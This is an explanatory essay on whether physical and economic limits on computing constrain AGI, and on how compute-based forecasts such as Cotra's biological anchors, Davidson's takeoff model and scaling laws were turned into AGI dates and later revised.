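These figures cover only the computation needed to run a system that already exists. Training one takes far more, because the system has to run many times while it learns. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but needed about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

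## Do the laws of physics stand in the way of machine intelligence?

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Someone who thinks AGI needs a thousand times more computing than companies can now afford might still expect AGI fairly soon, if chips keep improving. Physics partly determines whether chips can keep improving.

People who say that computers are near their limits may mean any of three kinds of limit. The laws of physics limit every machine that anyone could build. Other limits apply only to the present design, which connects silicon transistors with metal wires. The third kind is economic, because a machine that engineers know how to build may cost more than anyone will pay. Only the limits set by physics are permanent, and today's chips are far from them.

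### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1. A box containing one gas molecule, with a thin wall across the middle, can store a bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, you have to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. You can do this by taking out the wall, then slowly pushing in a piston from the right until it reaches the middle.

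The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. In a volume *v* the molecule exerts a pressure of kT/*v*, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve a volume V is

W = ∫ (kT/*v*) d*v*, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The molecule ends up with the same average energy it had at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. No other method can release less heat, because erasing turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the bit by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At 65°C, a plausible temperature for a busy chip, the Landauer limit is 3.24 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

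We can compare this with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022. One version draws 350 watts and does 378 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Suppose each operation erases 128 bits, which is only a guess. The least heat the chip could release in one second is then

128 × 378 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3.24 × 10<sup>-21</sup> ≈ 0.00016 joules,

or 0.16 millijoules. It actually releases 350 joules, roughly two million times as much.

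The size of the gap depends heavily on the guess that each operation erases 128 bits. A conventional circuit discards intermediate results at thousands of logic gates during each multiplication. If we count 10,000 erased bits per operation instead, the gap shrinks to a factor of just under 30,000.

We can split the gap of about two million into two factors: the energy per transistor switch and the number of switches per operation. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about 1.7 billion times a second. If half of the transistors switch at each tick, each switch uses about 5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> joules, 1,600 times the Landauer limit. The chip also makes about 180,000 switches per operation, 1,400 times the 128 erasures we assumed. Multiplying 1,600 by 1,400 gives about two million.

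Engineers can't eliminate the whole 1,600-fold gap to the Landauer limit. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and a switch that used only kT ln 2 would fail about half the time. The chance of an error falls roughly as *e*<sup>-E/kT</sup>, where E is the energy of the switch. For the H100 to run for a day or two without an error, E has to be about 58 kT, or 80 times the Landauer limit. A conventional circuit turns all of that energy into heat, so each switch could become only about 20 times more efficient.

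### The cost of moving data

Most of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers around. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes only a tiny fraction to the unit that does the arithmetic.

A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip to run language models, puts the energy used inside a memory chip at 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes as much energy as erasing 60 million bits at the Landauer limit.

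Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes much more energy than computing with it. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), a 32-bit operation takes 1.31 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits takes 250 to 450 picojoules from the fast memory beside an AI processor and about 1,300 from ordinary computer memory. Some surveys, such as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), give figures of up to 2,600 picojoules, but that number is for chips that were new in about 2008.

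These energy demands make the gap of two million a poor guide to how much chips can improve. Suppose arithmetic takes a tenth of a chip's power and moving data takes the rest. If the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would do only 11% more work per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that standard silicon technology could at best reach about 200 times the efficiency of the processors then in use, allowing for losses in the wires as well as the transistors.

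That is still a lot of room, and engineers have several ways to use it. One is to fetch each number from memory less often. If a language model stores each of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 8 bits, fetching a weight takes about 28 picojoules at the 3.44 picojoules per bit that *RPU* gives for current fast memory. On Nvidia's B200, which draws roughly 1,000 watts, the two operations that use the weight to produce one token take about 0.44 picojoules. For a single user, fetching the weight therefore takes around 60 times as much energy as using it. But if the chip produces tokens for 600 users at once, it can fetch the weight once for all of them, and the fetching adds only a tenth to the energy of the arithmetic. For this reason, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that figures for a chip's efficiency mean little without details of the workload.

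Engineers can also reduce the energy needed for each movement of data. *RPU* proposes a memory that uses 1.45 picojoules per bit, less than half the current figure, though it would cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte. The company Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, so data can travel a long way without leaving the silicon. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) measured the energy needed to send data 161 millimetres across one of these wafers and found it was about 34,000 times less per byte than over the link between two H100s. The advantage is largest when a model fits on one wafer. A wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so DeepSeek-V3 would need at least sixteen wafers.

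No law of physics sets a minimum energy for moving a bit one millimetre. Moving data on today's chips takes a lot of energy because they use metal wires at their current voltages. Light in an optical fibre already carries data over long distances with much less loss.

### Ways around the Landauer limit

Even the Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, you can't tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, and there is no physical minimum to the heat it gives off.

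A computer that never erased anything would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to avoid this. The computer does the calculation, copies out the answer, then runs every step backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing it. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. The circuits also have to switch slowly to waste little energy, so a reversible computer would need many more of them to do the same work in the same time.

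Since each switch in an H100 uses about 1,600 times the Landauer limit, avoiding that minimum would save less than a thousandth of the chip's energy. Reversible circuits might become useful before that limit matters, because they can also recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose when they charge and discharge wires. But no leading AI chip works this way, and there is little reason to expect one that does in the next few years.

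The Margolus-Levitin bound, which comes from quantum mechanics, limits how fast any physical system, including a reversible computer, can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum is 4E/h changes per second, where h is Planck's constant and E is the energy the system contains while it works, not the energy it uses up. This allows 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes per second for each joule. With just one joule, the bound is about 10<sup>18</sup> times the number of operations a B200 does per second. Even if each operation required 10,000 changes of state, the bound would still allow about 100 trillion times the B200's speed.

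### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but how its efficiency compares with a computer's depends on how much computation the brain does, which is very uncertain. The wattage alone therefore doesn't prove that computers are hopelessly inefficient, though people often cite it as proof. The table uses the B200's peak of 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule.

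| FLOP/s assumed for the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Compared with a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | one ninth as efficient |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 11 times as efficient |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,100 times as efficient |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 11,000 times as efficient |

*Data Gravity* uses the figure in the bottom row, which is ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. His middle estimate, 10<sup>15</sup>, gives the brain a much smaller advantage.

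The table overstates the chip's performance, because chips rarely run at their peak. Moving the data in Carlsmith's middle estimate would take 13 B200s, which would draw 650 times as much power as a brain. A machine that doesn't copy the brain's synapses might need fewer chips and less power. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information, despite its 100 trillion synapses, and that a gaming graphics card would probably be enough for human-level AGI. A hundred billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on such a card.

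For some tasks, chips may already use less energy than brains. Suppose a person takes half an hour to write a page of 500 words. At 20 watts, the writer's brain uses 36,000 joules. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 700 tokens for the same page. Generating them on a B200 chip that runs at 5% of its peak speed but draws full power takes about 230 joules. If the model first produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to around 33,000 joules, about as much as the writer's brain used.

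In any case, inefficiency on this scale isn't much of an obstacle. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 13 B200s costs $1.30 an hour.

### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is best known for methods of running large models with low-precision numbers, so he understands the hardware well. He thinks that AI has improved mainly because chips have, and that chips have almost stopped improving.

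Dettmers's argument starts with memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the chip still has to fetch the numbers from memory, and a larger memory is slower because parts of it are further away. He thinks a manufacturer could easily make a chip that does 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

He also argues that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but 4-bit numbers leave little room for further halving. He expects the gains from designing better racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

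This matters for AI because each step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. While chips were improving exponentially, companies could take those steps without increasing their spending exponentially. Dettmers believes this period is over and that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Part of his conclusion depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have a limited impact because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. That argument doesn't apply to forecasts about cognitive tasks.

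Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is also a vice president at Together AI, which sells AI computing and would benefit if customers believed him. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more from the same hardware, because leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu also argues that existing models don't yet show what the newest hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips and had yet to make full use of clusters of 100,000 or more new ones.

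Anyone can check the 20% against DeepSeek's published figures. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip, or 17% of the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. This is close enough to 20% that Fu's commercial interest is not a reason to doubt the figure.

But 20% utilisation leaves room for a fivefold gain at most, and engineers are unlikely to get all of it. Doubling utilisation to 40% would be another one-time improvement. Chips are also idle partly because they are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. The two men disagree mainly about how much of that waiting software can eliminate. Both thought AI agents were already useful when they discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast.

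### The chips of 2026

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is too strong. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could do 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per second, drew 300 watts and cost around $10,000. The B200 does 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> at the same precision, draws about 1,000 watts and costs perhaps $35,000. The B200 therefore does about five times as much computing per dollar and per joule, without counting any gain from lower precision.

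He is right that the improvement has become expensive, since the newer chip also costs more than three times as much and draws more than three times the power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that this has generally been true of GPUs, though it was not true of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* also gives Dettmers some support. Its model, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts that progress will stop between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't get any smaller. The predicted final speed is 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but this figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, and the model assumes no radically new technology. With 8-bit numbers, the B200 already exceeds that speed because it has special circuits for the low-precision multiplication that neural networks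 need.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, went on sale in 2026. Nvidia claims that a rack of these chips produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, at about a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Nvidia has an interest in a flattering comparison, and the gain could be much smaller on other workloads. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) describes changes throughout the system, from the GPU to the rack, that contribute to the claimed gain. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

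Vera Rubin doesn't refute Dettmers, because he expected rack-level gains to continue until 2026 or 2027. The systems that follow it will be a better test. In *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026), Shilov reports rumours that Nvidia's next rack design has slipped from 2027 to 2028. A year's delay would fit Dettmers's view that this sort of progress is getting harder, but it wouldn't mean progress has ended.

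The year's AI models are stronger evidence against Dettmers, who had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. Within a year, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Better training methods may have contributed more to this than better chips. If so, Fu puts too much weight on hardware, and Dettmers is wrong to expect AI to stop improving when hardware does.

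### Adding more chips

Even if Dettmers is right and chips never become more efficient, a company could still buy more of them. Efficiency determines how much computing you get for a given amount of power or money, but an AI system's abilities depend on its software and the total computing available to it.

Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support both her own brain and a larger one in the fetus. Data centres don't have this constraint, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains.

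Extra chips help only if the work can be divided among them. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a second chip won't make it faster. Training divides fairly well, because engineers can give each chip different text and then combine the adjustments that the chips calculate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, and other companies have used far more.

Signals take time to cross both brains and computers, but they can cross a large data centre faster than a brain. Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre. A fast nerve impulse, at 100 metres per second, takes a millisecond to travel ten centimetres, which is 200 times as long. The equipment that routes data between chips adds delay, but not enough to make the data centre slower than the brain.

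The harder problem is supplying the power, chips and money for larger training runs. Without gains in efficiency, a hundredfold increase in training compute needs a hundred times the energy. A training run that now draws 100 megawatts would need 10 gigawatts to finish in the same time, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A run that size is physically possible, but the resources for it might not be available quickly. A halt in chip efficiency would hardly delay AGI if it needs only a few times more computing than today's largest projects use, but could delay it by decades if it needs a million times more.

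## How were estimates of the brain turned into dates for AGI?

How long a slowdown in chips would delay AGI depends on how much computing AGI needs. Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters used an estimate of the human brain's computing instead and estimated when people could afford that much.

### Waiting for the hardware

The simplest method is to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, extend the trend in computer speed or price, and find the year when the trend reaches that estimate. The date isn't very sensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date five years too early, and one a thousand times too low makes it fifteen years too early.

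Hans Moravec, the roboticist who estimated the brain's speed by scaling up from the retina, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in about 2010. The hardware came early, in 2005, when the fastest supercomputer passed his estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. By then Moravec had already moved his date to 2040.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. He was too optimistic about the price. Nvidia's RTX 4090, one of the best gaming cards in 2023, cost $1,600 and did about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> 8-bit operations per second, a thirtieth of his figure. His date for AGI has held up better. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later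 co-founded DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, thinks this method has a surprisingly good track record compared with what most people said at the time. That seems a fair judgment of Kurzweil and Legg, whose date has not yet passed and no longer sounds eccentric, but it is generous to Moravec, who missed once and then moved his date by thirty years.

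The method's main weakness is that it counts only the computation needed to run a finished system, not the much larger amount needed to train one.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to correct this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by estimating the computation needed for training. Her report, written at Open Philanthropy and usually called Biological Anchors, forecasts "transformative AI". She defined this on the podcast AXRP (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI, though people who discuss her forecast usually treat it as one for AGI.

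Her procedure works like this:

1. Choose several biological quantities, and turn each into a range for the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Give each range a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and combine them into a single distribution.
3. For each later year, shift the distribution down to allow for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
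4. For the same year, estimate the largest training run anyone would pay for, by multiplying the money they would spend by the FLOP a dollar would buy.
5. The share of the distribution below that amount is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year.

These are the anchors, with Cotra's own figures:

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
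| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Size of the brain | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Size of the brain and information in human DNA | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Size of the brain | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Size of the brain | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
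| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | | more than evolution | 10% |

Later summaries don't always match the report. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10<sup>45</sup>, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, largely because AI systems need much more experience than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of play. She then raised the median from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, because training runs in much of the original range were so cheap that some company should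 already have trained transformative AI, and none had.

To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared, about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, by the computation that animals' brains were doing at a typical moment. Nearly all of that computation came from tiny creatures. She assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at once, each doing about as much as a nematode worm, 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. Together they would do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every second, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the whole period.

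The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. For these anchors Cotra assumed that the finished system would do 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then estimated how much experience a network of that size needs from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the training of smaller networks:

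training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

F is the FLOP the system does per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples it needs. In one of her worked cases, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, which gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples for a network with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.

H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. The answer comes within about a second if the system is predicting the next word, but might take months if it is running a company. With a medium horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. Cotra's median is about a seventh of that, presumably because she combined ranges of values instead of single ones.

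H was her biggest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills quickly, and she thought evolution had selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. A machine might need equally slow feedback to acquire it, but engineers might find shortcuts. They can reward behaviour that usually leads to success later, and a long task may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned to win 20-minute matches with a horizon of about two minutes.

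The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years but far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact system. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for training about every two to three years, up to a limit, which for the short-horizon anchor was a hundredfold improvement by 2100. If all the anchors were too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century.

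The model gave a probability of about 46% by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra's own median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, makes the arithmetic simple. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Suppose AGI needs 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 10<sup>12</sup> times as much. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

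12 / log<sub>10</sub> *g*.

At 3.6-fold a year, AGI would arrive in about 22 years, in 2042, and at 10.7-fold, in about 12 years, in 2032.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI's effect on its own development. Like Cotra, he assumed that some amount of compute would be enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms and that better software reduces that amount. But in his model, AI takes over a growing share of chip and algorithm design before it can do everything. That makes effective compute grow faster, which produces AI that can take over more of the work. Useful AI also attracts more investment.

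The length of this period depends on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate the easiest 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows at a steady 2.5-fold a year, crossing it takes ten years. The feedback Davidson describes shortens that considerably. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

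The feedback isn't automatically explosive, because the model assumes improvements get harder to find as research goes on. Alexander says the model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives Davidson's date as 2040.

### What the growth rates turned out to be

In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox (2025) compared Davidson's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Crox found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in the original model. Alexander discusses this comparison but gives the measured rate as 10.7-fold.

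Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, but this is probably a slip. He uses the same number for the measured growth in physical compute, and Cotra's assumptions multiply out to something much closer to Crox's 2.5:

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumptions | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
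| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

The slip changes the date. At 2.5-fold growth a year, compute takes 30 years instead of 22 to rise from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, and it gets there in 2050, the date Cotra gave.

Cotra's largest single error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she based mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

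Cotra reduced this to about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers could work directly towards a fixed test on photographs but could not practise on transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and that many readers would want to change it.

Even 1.7-fold would have been too low. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on the most advanced models still had many to find. The measured rate is uncertain, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for a far higher one.

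Alexander thinks that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In the simple example, this correction moves the date from about 2050 to 2036. Correcting only the growth in physical compute moves it almost as far, to 2038. The forecast underestimated that growth partly because it ignored that companies were also running their chips for longer on each model.

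The growth rate turns out to matter more than the choice of anchor. This table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it grew steadily from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020:

| Anchor | At 2.5-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
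| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

The anchors are spread over 32 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. The later dates in the right-hand column assume that today's growth continues for another decade, which shortages of money, chips or power could prevent.

Cotra tried different values for her inputs, but she entered each growth rate as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates a higher probability. According to Alexander, her model gave a less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

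### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that better numbers would not fix the method. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how it differs.

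In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He also thought most errors would put the date too late, because a calculation based on a known method that needs a lot of hardware tends to miss that researchers look for methods that need less.

Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, and Yudkowsky tested this against history. At that rate, algorithms would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. Yudkowsky found that absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. The later measurements support him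 on this point.

The comparison with 20 watts is less fair, because Cotra did not assume that a machine would learn as efficiently as a brain. In her neural-network anchors, she took only the size of the system from the brain and based the rest on experience with real networks. Her estimate of the size may still be much too large. DeepSeek-V3 can write and program with about 450 times fewer parameters than she assumed, although it falls well short of AGI.

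Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but thought the anchors could still show which dates were too early or too late to be plausible. This is a more modest use of the model, but it still depends on the growth rates, which were wrong and made the late 2020s look much less likely than they should have.

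Alexander's 2026 essay partly defends Cotra. He argues that she was right about the hard parts, since AI improved fairly smoothly and mainly through more compute, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky had expected. The strangest anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving the median near the medium-horizon anchor. With Crox's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. Alexander also grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, since either existing methods would work sooner or researchers would find better ones.

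He rules out the short-horizon anchor partly because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and they aren't AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, that is evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable systems than she expected.

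A critic of Alexander's essay replied that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produced them is sound. The critic argued that how much computation nematodes do has no obvious bearing on how people evolved, so an anchor based almost entirely on nematode computation should have made readers doubt the other anchors. The critic also argued that the change Yudkowsky predicted did happen. From 2024, companies improved their AI models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which Cotra's model left out because it focused on training compute. The critic saw little reason to give Cotra credit for the method, since her date was wrong and Yudkowsky's criticism was right.

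The objection about worms has little effect on the date, because the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight and lies far above the median. The objection about reasoning is stronger, although longer reasoning takes more computation each time someone uses the model, so it can't replace training indefinitely. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but "before 2050" is not much help to someone planning for a particular decade.

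Alexander's corrected date of 2030 isn't a success yet either. It relies on growth rates that nobody had measured in 2020, and he judges it by how well it agrees with current forecasts. The AI Futures Project still projects training compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much AGI needs. Instead, it extrapolates from the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, which it considers better evidence.

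## What dates do trends in computing and AI ability suggest?

Forecasters can extrapolate trends in AI itself instead of using the brain as a guide. They need a quantity that grows, its growth rate, and the level it must reach for AGI or an earlier milestone. Researchers can measure the growth rates of several quantities fairly well, but the required level is mostly a guess.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the error, which researchers call the loss, closely followed this formula:

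L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learned from. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though other researchers later got somewhat different values from the same experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the formula also relates loss to compute.

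DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term comes to 0.083 and the data term to 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the data, and took about as much compute to train. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99, and Chinchilla did perform better.

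This is what the formula predicts if engineers spend more compute and divide the increase equally between size and data:

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's, 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 16.3% |

Engineers can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before they train it. But they can't tell from the formula whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can write a working program. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. If a model learns to get the last line of a calculation right, it gains a valuable ability, but its average loss hardly changes.

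Long tasks make the relationship even less direct. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. The model finishes 37% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Someone who tested only the whole task would see an ability appear suddenly, although the model had improved smoothly. To predict when that would happen, a forecaster would need to know how the loss relates to the success rate per step, how many steps the task has, and whether the model can notice and fix its mistakes.

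### OpenAI's perplexity figures

AI companies have the best data on how loss relates to ability, but they rarely publish it. OpenAI released some on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token. If a model gave 50% to one correct token and 25% to another, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04.

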